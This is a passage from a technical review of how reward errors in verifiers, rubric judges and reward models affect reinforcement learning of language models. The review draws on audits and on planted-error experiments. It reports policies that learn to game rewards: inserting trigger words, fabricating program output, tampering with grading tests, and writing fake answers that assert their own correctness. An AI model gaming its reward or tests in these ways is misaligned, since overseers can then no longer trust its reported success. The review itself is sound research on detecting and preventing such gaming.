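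Science is rare in GURU and its rule-based rewards are much worse, but this doesn't support the second link, because a rule-based verifier doesn't learn from labels and so a shortage of them can't explain the gap. The more likely cause is the variety of science answers, which is why *General-Reasoner* introduced its own verifier. A verifier's settings also affect its recall. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all of them equivalent to the reference. That spread is about as wide as the gap between mathematics and science, so a recall figure reflects the verifier and its settings as much as the domain.

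Where the answer has a single fixed form, as in GURU's simulation problems, a domain's rarity shouldn't affect how accurately the verifier grades it. This is an inference from how exact matching works, since the published audits concentrate on mathematics rather than on rare domains. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) provides some indirect support. It compares policies trained with rule-based and model-based verifiers, and a strong model-based verifier mattered most where answers were hard to check. The paper suggests that the choice of verifier matters less on DeepScaleR, a mathematics collection, because many of its answers are plain numbers.

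Even rule-based verifiers can grant reward by mistake. Gupta and Joshi mention a mathematics verifier that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more, presumably because its tolerance grows with the size of the number. This error would show up far more often in a domain full of large integers than in one with small integers.

### Language models as verifiers

Verifiers built from language models tend instead to accept wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, is an exception. In a separate test, it accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. J is similar for the two, at 0.50 for the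 language model and 0.59 for AceMath, although the language model accepts far more wrong answers.

Test suites for code also tend to err by granting reward too easily, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, an automated attacker found a known-wrong patch that passed the tests on 18.4% of sampled software-repair tasks with one attempt, and on 28.5% with repeated attempts. When a language model wrote replacement tests, 61.9% of them were defective and rejected the reference patch. The direction of the error depends on what a checker tests and who wrote it, so checkers in two domains that both use "execution-based rewards" can err in opposite directions.

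Huang and colleagues also tested general-verifier, GURU's science verifier. In their mathematics audit, it accepted 96% to 98% of right answers, and at least 98% of the answers it accepted were right. They also wrote fake answers to 471 mathematics problems, such as gibberish, a lone symbol, or text that opened with an assurance that the answer was correct. General-verifier accepted 22% of the fakes that opened with an assurance, 18% of the gibberish and 6% of the lone symbols. Another trained verifier, xVerify-3B, accepted at most about 1% of the fakes in each of the six main categories.

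General-verifier writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and text in the response can steer that reasoning, whereas xVerify outputs a verdict directly. General-verifier was nevertheless more accurate on normal answers. Of the correct answers that the Hugging Face rules had rejected, it recovered 86%, compared with 78% for xVerify-3B, at the same precision. A developer who chose a verifier for a rare domain by accuracy alone could easily pick the more exploitable one. Using a larger model doesn't reliably solve the problem either. A general 72-billion-parameter model accepted 1.2% of the fakes on average, while a mathematics-specialized model of the same size accepted 12%.

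### Difficulty

Some verifiers have no reference answer and must work out whether a response is right. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied such verifiers in *Variation in Verification*, using 15 language models that each answered problems and judged the others' answers. The problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and natural-language reasoning. They measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate of all 15 models over 64 attempts each.

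Verifiers recognized correct answers far less often on harder problems. According to Gupta and Joshi's account of the results, the verifier wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Zhou and colleagues attributed part of this to verifiers solving the problem themselves and comparing answers. When GPT-4o wrongly rejected a response to a hard problem, its own reasoning contained a mistake in 39.1% of cases. The rate at which verifiers caught wrong answers did not change consistently with difficulty.

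The main effect of difficulty is therefore fewer rewards, but a larger share of those rewards also goes to wrong responses. Suppose a verifier accepts 5% of wrong responses at every difficulty. On hard problems, the policy is right 5% of the time and the verifier accepts 51% of its right responses. Out of 100 responses, the verifier then rewards about 2.6 right ones and 4.8 wrong ones. On easy problems with a 95% success rate, it rewards about 94 right ones and 0.25 wrong ones. A right response to a hard problem still receives ten times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so random errors of this kind needn't mislead the policy. But if the rewarded mistakes share some feature, the verifier rewards that feature more often than it rewards a correct method.

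On hard multiple-choice reasoning problems, verifiers did worse than chance, so J was negative. Zhou and colleagues explain this with an extreme case in which a question has three options and the verifier always picks the same wrong one. It then rejects every right response and accepts only the wrong responses that make the same mistake. If wrong responses split evenly between the two wrong options, J is −0.5. Extra weight on such problems would train the policy to copy the verifier's mistakes. Verifiers didn't do worse than chance in mathematics, where answers are open-ended, or on questions with ten options, where two models seldom make the same wrong choice.

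A rare domain can be easy, but rarity and difficulty coincide when a developer gives a domain more weight because the policy performs badly there. Weighting by poor performance therefore upweights domains where the reward model is unreliable more often than weighting by prompt counts alone does.

### Rubrics in medicine and science

For open-ended questions, developers often write a list of criteria for each prompt, called a rubric, and a language model judges which criteria a response meets. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges with the majority verdict of three frontier models on 1,000 prompts each from medicine and science. The table shows errors as a share of all criteria, so it doesn't give false-positive rates, false-negative rates or J.

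| Judge | Medicine: wrongly credited | Medicine: wrongly denied | Science: wrongly credited | Science: wrongly denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

As a judge, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about twice as many criteria in science as in medicine, even though science had more training prompts (19,806 against 12,519). Qwen3-30B-A3B made more of these errors in medicine. The domains barely differed with GPT-OSS-120B, the strongest of the three judges. Which domain was less reliable therefore depended on the judge, and a better judge removed most of the gap without any change to the prompt mixture.

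All three judges erred mainly by granting undeserved credit. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from their training runs by cause. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 35%, the judge inferred something the response didn't state, and in 29%, it accepted a related idea in place of the required one. A policy can learn to write responses that trigger all of these errors, for instance by touching on many topics without making the required point about any of them.

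A judge can also get every criterion right and still produce a bad reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines rubrics for medical consultations that add up the points for each criterion. A response that misses the one decision that matters can recover the points with advice nobody asked for. In one example, the instruction to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters. A policy trained on such sums covered more of the rubric, but its answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's by physicians' separate criteria. An audit that checks the verdict on each criterion would not detect this problem.

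### Reward models by language

Reward models learn from comparisons, so the first two links apply to them more directly. The clearest evidence comes from languages. *RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) translated three English preference datasets into Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia, four Indian languages with little training data. It then measured how often two open reward models scored the preferred response higher, where random guessing would get 50%.

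The two models averaged 53% over all languages and datasets, ranging from 51% in Manipuri to 55% in Odia. Individual results ranged from 44% to 63%. In Santali alone, the larger model scored 44% on a safety dataset and 61% on a dataset about helpful and harmless answers. For one request, which asked how to hotwire cars, the reward model scored the safe reply above the unsafe one in English and Hindi, but in Bodo it gave the safe reply −3.64 and the unsafe reply −2.45. By the optimum formula, with β at 0.5, that gap would multiply the odds of the unsafe reply relative to the safe one by about 11.

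The Hindi result complicates the explanation. Developers train most open reward models on comparisons in a few well-resourced languages, and earlier work found that reward models trained on English often transfer to other languages. Ghosal and colleagues attribute the difference between Hindi and Bodo partly to Hindi's better representation in the underlying language model's training text. A domain with few comparisons may therefore still have usable rewards if it is well represented in that text. Transfer has limits even among better-resourced languages, and Ghosal and colleagues cite persistent gaps between English and other languages on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark.

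Results from their remedy, RELIC, also suggest that the reward models have some relevant knowledge they don't use. RELIC leaves the reward model unchanged and adds to its input examples of good and bad responses from related languages, such as Hindi and Bengali. A separate model learns to pick the examples that best help the reward model tell good responses from bad. This raised average accuracy from 53% to 65%, which still leaves about one pair in three in the wrong order.

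Pairwise accuracy is a limited measure of how easily a policy could hack a reward model. Each misordered pair contains an underrated good response and an overrated bad one, so the score can't show which kind of error dominates. It also can't show whether the errors follow a pattern. For example, a reward model that scores Bodo text almost at random and one that consistently prefers longer Bodo answers could both have 50% accuracy, but the first gives the policy little to learn, while the second gives it an easy exploit.

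### Reward models by subject

The pattern by subject is much less clear. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and a flawed one. For law, policy and compliance, two attorneys wrote or revised the good responses, and a language model rewrote each one with a single serious flaw at almost the same length. The general pairs came from an existing test of chat responses.

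On average, eight open reward models preferred the good response in 77% of the professional pairs and 73% of the general ones, and five of the eight did better on the professional pairs. This is evidence against a simple rule that specialized subjects get worse rewards, but it doesn't show that law is easier to score than chat, because the flaws differ between the two groups. Results varied far more within the professional pairs than between the two groups. One reward model preferred the good response in every pair with one kind of broken reasoning, but in only 21% of pairs where the flawed response left out necessary caveats. A policy trained on legal questions with that reward model could learn to sound more certain than the law justifies.

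The same eight models did worst in ordinary chat when a correct, plainly written response was paired with an incorrect one that was longer or more heavily formatted. The hard part of RM-Bench, another benchmark, uses such pairs. The table shows how often the reward models preferred the correct response.

| Domain | Lowest of eight | Average | Highest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 17% | 30% | 55% |
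| Code | 25% | 35% | 52% |
| Mathematics | 31% | 50% | 70% |
| Safety, prompts to answer | 45% | 65% | 86% |
| Safety, prompts to refuse | 89% | 94% | 98% |

Chat is not an underrepresented domain for reward models, yet seven of the eight scored below 33% on it. The eight include versions of both reward models that Ghosal and colleagues tested, and those two scored 32% and 33%, lower than either scored in any of the four Indian languages. The tests aren't comparable in difficulty, because RM-Bench's hard pairs deliberately set style against correctness. But a score of 32% shows a consistent preference for the wrong feature, which a policy can exploit more easily than random errors. More chat comparisons won't remove that preference if annotators also tend to pick the longer answer.

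### Do rare preferences have circuits of their own?

*Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (Liu, 2025) proposes a mechanism for the second link. On this account, a reward model develops separate circuits (groups of neurons that work together) for common and rare kinds of preference. Circuits for rare preferences receive little training, so they produce inconsistent and overconfident scores, which policy training then exploits. The idea extends earlier findings that language models process rare words with specialized groups of neurons.

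This is a hypothesis, and the paper contains no experiments. It states without proof a bound in which the extra error on rare inputs shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of rare examples. The simple comparison estimate has the same rate, which would hold with or without separate circuits. Liu proposes a usable test, which is to find neurons that respond more strongly to rare inputs, alter their activity, and see whether the scores change. The result would support the hypothesis only if scores changed much more in rare domains than in common ones.

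The HARVE experiments suggest that reward models have a weakness that is shared across domains. In the models that Liu, Bo and colleagues studied, the score is the product of an internal representation of the response and a fixed vector. They used law, policy and compliance pairs that had fooled each model to estimate which directions in the representation were associated with the flaws, then removed those directions from the vector. This improved seven of the eight models on the hard chat pairs in RM-Bench, and one rose from 17% to 54%. If errors in professional subjects came only from separate circuits, removing these directions would not have helped with chat. Some errors could still be specific to rare domains, and those in Bodo may well be an example.

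### What changes when the policy does

All these figures describe fixed sets of responses, and error rates can change as the policy does. Zhou and colleagues report the largest measured difference in error rates between models being judged. Qwen2.5-72B, judging mathematics without a reference answer, rejected 68% of wrong solutions by a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Even if it accepted every correct solution, its J would drop from 0.68 to 0.17.

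Weaker models contradict themselves or make arithmetic mistakes, which a verifier can catch without understanding the problem. Stronger models more often make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it. Verifiers that wrote long chains of reasoning also caught fewer errors by stronger models, though the decline was milder. So when a policy improves in a domain, the verifier's false-positive rate there can rise.

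That comparison is between different models, not between stages of one training run. A verifier with a reference answer should be less affected, because it only has to compare answers, and Gupta and Joshi treat drift in that setting as a hypothesis. The rule-based verifiers drifted somewhat in the other direction. Huang and colleagues found that these verifiers rejected more correct answers from stronger models, partly because only stronger models solve the problems whose answers are hard to match.

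Mahmoud and colleagues tracked the rubric judges during training. Every 25 steps, they measured what share of the criteria the judge had begun crediting since the last check were rejected by all three frontier models. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so science started higher but rose less. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise.

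The share of new credits awarded by mistake could have risen without the judge becoming less accurate, if the policy ran out of real improvements while the judge kept making mistakes at a constant rate. The mix of causes also hardly changed during training, as the policy produced more of the same kinds of error. An early audit could have found those kinds but would have underestimated their share of later reward.

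The way auditors search also affects which errors they find. *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) compares three ways to find responses that a reward model misjudges. Random edits and edits aimed at chosen attributes don't use the reward model's scores. The third method uses them to guide a well-behaved language model, which writes a response one token at a time, choosing among its likely next tokens the one that lowers the score most. The result should be a good response with an undeservedly low score. A second version of this search uses a badly behaved model and picks the tokens that raise the score.

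The two unguided methods found overrated bad responses reasonably well but largely missed underrated good ones, which the guided search did find. An audit that relies on unguided edits in a rare domain could therefore underestimate how often the reward model underrates good responses.

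## Experiments with planted reward errors

An audit can find mistakes in a reward, but showing whether a policy will learn to exploit them requires a training run in which the researcher can see both the true reward and the proxy. Researchers usually start with a scorer that is correct by definition, degrade it in a known way, and train a policy on the degraded version.

### A gold reward model in place of annotators

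Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) established the experimental setup for learned reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human annotators. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses by marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, and then trained a policy against a proxy. Because the gold model could score any response, they could measure the true reward throughout the policy's training.

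True reward rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy reward went on rising. The gain in true reward fitted a simple curve in d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N sampling, the curve is

gain in true reward = d × (a − b × d)

where a and b are constants for each proxy. The peak is at d = a/(2b), so halving b lets the policy move twice as far before true reward starts to fall. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with log d in place of the last d.

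Ordinary random noise in the scores doesn't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting for a higher proxy score then still raises the expected true reward, by a fraction of the proxy gain equal to

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, true reward rises by half of any gain in proxy reward and never declines. Gao and colleagues concluded that the observed decline must come from noise with a differently shaped distribution or from another kind of error.

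Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of reward-model data. More comparisons gave higher true reward and less overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons left the true reward unchanged, while one pass over four times as many improved it substantially. This suggests that upweighting a thinly covered domain's comparisons in the reward model's loss may not fix the domain, because a weight, like a repeated pass, adds no new information. But they repeated the whole dataset, not one domain's share of it.

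They found no clean formula for the effect of data size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied one. In their theory, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may use. Moving further than about log M therefore gains nothing and risks overoptimization. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak true reward, far more than growth in proportion to M or √M did, though with the smallest proxy it was hard to tell apart from plain log M.

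Taken at face value, the formula gives a domain with 1,000 comparisons 60% of the KL budget of a domain with 100,000, and 77% of the gain. That is a small loss for a hundredfold shortage of data, provided the policy stops in time. If both domains train to the same KL divergence, the one with fewer comparisons overshoots its budget first. However, Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-N selection and an idealized reweighting of sampled responses, not policy training.

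### Random errors mostly slow learning

Verifier experiments can plant noise more directly, by flipping some verdicts at random. In the idealized GRPO model of Rad and colleagues, the average advantage of right responses exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ, where J is the verifier's true positive rate minus its false positive rate and σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. The policy improves at a speed proportional to this gap. When about half of the responses are right, the noise changes σ little, so the speed of learning is roughly proportional to J.

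On hard prompts, the kind of error matters too. With a verifier that has J = 0.7 and a policy that is right 5% of the time, the same equation gives 83% of the error-free learning speed if all the errors are false negatives, but only 32% if they are all false positives. Random false positives increase the spread of the rewards, which GRPO divides by. If the policy is right half the time, the learning speed is 73% for both kinds of error. A rare domain that is also hard therefore loses more from random false positives than you would expect from its J alone, even when the policy has nothing to exploit.

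Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems at several values of J. Accuracy rose when J was positive, barely changed when J was zero, and fell when J was negative. Reward errors lowered final accuracy as well as slowing learning. At J = 0.3, Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% with correct rewards.

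Other experiments in their survey show that tolerance for reward errors varies widely. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, which lowers J to 0.2, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72.0%, against 75.9% with correct rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. El Mansouri and colleagues found losses between 0.2 and 30.7 points in runs of fixed length with a KL penalty and without GRPO's usual clipping rule. Gupta and Joshi point out that with a KL penalty the policy settles at a point that depends on J, so longer training may not recover the loss. This is when giving a noisy domain extra weight is a sensible correction.

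### Errors the policy can trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) give the clearest comparison of random and exploitable errors. They used decimal arithmetic problems, where a program can check every answer exactly. They planted one error at a time in this perfect verifier and trained two models for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The table shows the models' accuracy on new problems after training. Before training, they scored 20.6% and 16.2%.

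| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with a certain polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
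| Accepts any response with a certain word associated with program code | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Accepting a random half of all wrong answers lowered the Qwen model's score by about 3 points. Accepting answers that contained one particular word lowered it by 21 or 85 points, depending on the word. When the word was a polite opener, the policy mostly kept doing the arithmetic and added the word at the start. With the other word, it wrote imitation programs and made up their output.

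The two failures have different mechanisms. Once the policy uses a trigger in every response, all responses in a group earn the same reward, so learning stops and accuracy stays where it was. Collapse occurs only when the habit the policy picks up along with the trigger also interferes with solving the problem.

Egashira and colleagues measured this with the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage, under the true reward, of the responses that contained a trigger before training. A positive value means that responses with the trigger tend to be better than average. They then trained OLMo3-7B on about 60 three-word phrases, one per run. Each phrase initially appeared in 5% to 15% of responses. Four of the runs show the pattern.

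| Conditional advantage of the phrase | Initial frequency | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau whether they were common or rare, because they spread along with correct answers. When the conditional advantage was negative, a common phrase caused collapse, but a rarer one did almost no harm because the policy learned to solve the problems correctly and used the phrase less and less.

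The damage in these results looks more like a threshold effect than a proportional one. Between the last two rows, the conditional advantage times the initial frequency only doubles, while the outcome goes from nearly normal training to total failure. Both factors clearly matter, but their product is a poor guide to the size of the damage, contrary to Gupta and Joshi's summary that the damage follows it. A threshold would make the consequences of a rare exploit hard to predict from an audit.

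The harm also depended on how often the code-related word earned undeserved reward. When it did so 80% of the time instead of always, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the word, and training was close to normal. An instruction-tuned model that never produced the word was also unharmed.

The initial error rate also did not predict the outcome. Egashira and colleagues changed the verifier that accepted near misses so that it accepted only those on one side of the right answer. This stricter verifier made fewer mistakes at the start but produced worse policies, apparently because it led them to consistently overestimate or consistently underestimate.

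Systematic false negatives were much less harmful, even in an extreme case where the verifier rejected every answer written in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual. This workaround requires the verifier to accept some kind of response. If it rejects every response in a domain, the policy gets no signal there, however heavily the domain is weighted.

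### Making an exploit more common

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) varied frequency directly, whereas the phrases that Egashira and colleagues compared also differed in other ways. The policy could pass by solving a number puzzle or by tampering with the small programming exercise that contained it. A separate check on the original puzzle gave the exact true reward.

Only two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, of which 1.2% happened to contain cheating. During subsequent reinforcement learning, two of these models cheated in 80% to 90% of responses at their peak, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model still hardly cheated.

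In a further experiment, the fine-tuning set stayed at 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheating examples. All three models tested started cheating earlier when that percentage was higher. In one model, the share of cheating responses eventually reached about 80% at all three percentages. The other two ended up cheating less when only 5% of the examples were cheating examples. The initial frequency of an exploit therefore has a causal effect on when cheating starts, but its effect on the final amount of cheating varies between policies.

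### Planted biases in rubric judges

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted reward errors in open-ended tasks. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on two sets of prompts, one for instruction following and one for health questions. A language model scored each response against a rubric, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the response had a particular feature. The features were certain words, a certain layout, a blessing, and praise for the response itself. Because the rubric score and the bonus were separate, they could see when the bonus began to drive training.

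The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations of feature and domain, starting between steps 68 and 478. It never did in the other two, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the rewarded behaviour was too rare in those domains for the policy to find in the time available. The same bonus could have quite different effects in the two domains. The policy began exploiting the bonus for certain words at step 116 in instruction following but not until step 460 in health, and it began exploiting the layout bonus at step 301 in instruction following but never did in health.

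Hacking started earlier when the feature was more common in successful responses relative to unsuccessful ones. Wang and colleagues measured this with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, dividing the odds of the feature among successful responses by its odds among unsuccessful ones. The three features with ratios above 0.9 took hold by step 116, while the other three took at least 300 steps. This agrees with Egashira's finding that a trigger spreads more easily when it accompanies correct work, though six runs are weak evidence of a relationship.

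Once hacking began, the share of responses with the feature usually rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The layout bonus was the exception. Even when asked directly for that layout, the model produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Training with a planted bias could leave the model worse than it was before training. On the health benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. After training with the bonus for self-praise, it scored 36.1.

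### Where the gains in reward go

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used deliberately weak rewards instead of a single planted trigger. Their models received an image and a question, and had to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. The weakest reward scored only the structure of the output and strongly favoured refusal. A much larger vision-language model judged which responses were hacks.

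With the weakest reward, the judge classified 42.6% of a 2-billion-parameter model's responses as hacks. Yao and colleagues also looked at only the prompts where reinforcement learning had raised the proxy reward above the starting model's. In several settings, hacks made up a larger share of responses to these prompts than of all responses, which wouldn't happen if training had merely left old failures in place.

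Yao and colleagues also compared clear inputs with ambiguous ones, where the right choice between answering and refusing was less obvious. With the weakest reward, hacking rose from 42.6% on clear inputs to 48.1% on ambiguous ones. With a reward that also checked the answer, it rose from 25.5% to 30.6%. They therefore advise against adding ambiguous examples without first improving the reward. This is close to advice about domain weights, but they compared two kinds of data and did not test a range of weights.

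One experiment is relevant to developers who remove GRPO's division by the standard deviation to make a domain weight take effect. Yao and colleagues gave a large reward to one fixed refusal and a penalty to every other response. Models trained with GRPO hacked the reward in 48% to 53% of responses, compared with 67% to 68% for RLOO, which subtracts an average but doesn't divide. They attribute GRPO's lower rate to the division, which they say dilutes extreme rewards. The division can't be the whole explanation, because DAPO also divides, and the smallest model trained with it hacked 67% of the time.

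### Scarce legitimate reward

A policy has a stronger incentive to exploit a reward error when legitimate solutions earn little. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two small models medium and hard programming problems and allowed them to alter the tests that graded them, but didn't instruct them to do so. In roughly the first 10 training steps, the models tried to alter the tests but mostly failed, because the altered tests still contained checks that their own programs couldn't pass. From about step 10 to step 25, they turned to solving the problems, with little success. They then went back to altering the tests, this time successfully, and this behavior dominated the rest of training. The same sequence appeared in both models with five random seeds each.

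Wu and Tang tested whether scarce reward caused the models to return to tampering. Given easier problems, one of the two models kept solving them and never returned to tampering, while the other solved fewer and did return. They then limited how many correct responses could count toward each update. Lowering the limit in stages from 50 to 10 made both models return to tampering sooner, although the problems and the available exploit stayed the same.

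This matters for domains that get extra weight because the policy performs badly in them. Egashira's policy ignored a trigger that worked half the time, but it could learn to solve 86% of the problems. In a domain where honest attempts succeed only 20% of the time, the same trigger would yield more than twice as much reward as honest attempts. None of these experiments tested that case, but Wu and Tang's results suggest that a developer shouldn't count on the policy ignoring the trigger.

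### What a domain weight could change

None of these studies varied domain weights, so their implications for weighting are inferences. The most direct inference is that sampling a domain more often could determine whether a policy finds an exploit, because the policy gets more attempts. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Li and colleagues in which ten runs differed only in their random seed, and five collapsed onto responses that a judge wrongly accepted. Chance evidently plays a large part in whether a policy finds an exploit. A larger loss weight would more strongly reinforce whatever the policy finds.

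A higher loss weight could also make the policy start exploiting a reward error before training ends. In theory, a weight of 3 is roughly equivalent to three times as many steps early in training. If that held in Wang's health experiment, the policy would exploit the bonus for certain words at about step 153 instead of step 460, so a 400-step run would reach the exploit at a weight of 3 but not at a weight of 1.

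However, the same weight also speeds up honest learning. In Egashira's run with the rarer harmful phrase, correct answers spread and the phrase disappeared. Tripling the speed of both processes shouldn't change which one prevails. Extra weight is most dangerous where honest progress stops early, for instance because the remaining problems are too hard for the policy, since later updates then have little to reinforce except errors. Wu and Tang's limit on correct responses changed the balance between honest and dishonest reward. A uniform domain weight doesn't change that balance, but a weight that favours the hardest prompts within a domain would.

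### Faulty tests that did little harm

The best evidence against assuming the worst about reward errors comes from a study of naturally occurring errors, not planted ones. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short programming tasks from MBPP, a public collection. One set of runs used the original tests, about three per task, which accept many wrong programs, and the other used about a hundred extra tests per task instead. Each set had five runs of 400 steps, and Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance.

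The original tests gave 8.37 points more training reward. On held-out tasks, which Zhang always scored with the extra tests, the two sets of models differed by only 0.20 points, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75. Yet on the training tasks that an earlier audit flagged as having weak tests, 45.9% of rewarded responses were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other training tasks.

The policy seems to have earned reward for mistakes it already made, without learning to make more of them. Untrained models produced the same wrong outputs on most of the tasks with persistent errors. When right and wrong programs in a group both passed, they earned equal reward, so the reward did not favour the wrong ones. The wrong programs also had little in common. On the task with the most wrong programs, all 55 that Zhang confirmed as wrong differed from one another.

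Zhang then ran two other models for 800 steps on the same tasks, and the share of false positives among rewarded responses still didn't grow. Doubling the steps is the closest these experiments come to doubling a domain's weight, so the result is some evidence that extra weight can be harmless even with poor tests. For one of the models, however, three runs were too few to rule out a modest rise.

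The false-positive figures also overstate how bad the original tests were. When Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded false positives from the first model, only 47.6% contained code that was definitely wrong. Most of the others came from faults in the extra tests or their inputs, or from differences in convention.

The policies were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the weaknesses differed from task to task. A policy that learned one of Egashira's trigger words could use it on every problem. A rare domain whose tests all omit the same check would be closer to Egashira's case than to Zhang's, even if its measured false-positive rate were lower.

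## Experiments that upweight small groups when a model is fitted to labels

The planted-error experiments did not vary domain weights. Researchers have varied weights mostly in supervised learning, fitting a model to labelled examples when some groups have few of them. Developers fit reward models in the same way, so these experiments are evidence on whether extra weight on a rare domain's comparisons would make a reward model more accurate there. If it did, a developer could correct the reward model's scores before training a policy on them.

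### What a weight does to an estimate

A weight can't supply information that the labels lack. Statisticians express this through the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise estimate:

n_eff = (w₁ + … + w_n)² / (w₁² + … + w_n²)

Suppose a reward model has 10,000 comparisons from chat and 100 from chemistry, and the developer gives each chemistry comparison a weight of 100 so that the two domains count equally. The weights add up to 20,000 and their squares to 1,010,000, so the effective sample size falls from 10,100 to 396.

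If a feature has the same value in both domains, as a source list might, the standard error of its estimated value rises from 0.02 to 0.10 under the earlier approximation of 2/√n. If a feature occurs only in chemistry, all the relevant weights are 100 and cancel, so the effective sample size remains 100 and the standard error remains 0.2.

The weight does help chemistry when a feature should have different values in the two domains but the model can give it only one. If a source list is worth 0 in chat and 1 in chemistry, an unweighted fit gives it a value of about 0.01, and the weighted fit gives about 0.47. Chemistry scores improve and chat scores get worse by a similar amount. Shifting error from chemistry to chat can be a sensible choice, but the chemistry labels are as sparse as before.

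### Training on the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimization, or *group DRO*, doesn't fix the weights in advance. It looks for the model that minimizes

max over groups g of (average loss in g)

The algorithm starts with equal weights. At each step it multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × the group's current loss), where η is a step size, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and updates the model on the weighted loss. If one group's loss stays at 0.9 and another's at 0.3, with η at 0.01, the first group has about 20 times the weight of the second after 500 steps. MT-GRPO, a multi-task version of GRPO, applies the worst-group idea to reinforcement learning.

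*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) tested group DRO on three datasets that each contain a misleading shortcut. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water, and the smallest group is waterbirds on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Sentences with words such as "never" usually contradict the other sentence, and the smallest group is sentences that contain such a word but do follow.

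Large networks trained to convergence without group weights got at least 99.9% of the training examples right, even in the worst group. On new examples, worst-group accuracy was only 60.0% on Waterbirds, 41.1% on CelebA and 65.7% on MultiNLI. Group DRO raised the Waterbirds figure to 76.9% but hardly changed the other two. Once a network fits every training example, every group has little loss left, so no group stands out as the worst one to upweight. The small groups did badly because accuracy dropped between training examples and new ones, and weights on the training loss don't act on that drop directly.

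Fixed weights fade for a related reason. If a network classifies an example correctly by a margin m, the loss is roughly exp(−m), and

w × exp(−m) = exp(−(m − log w))

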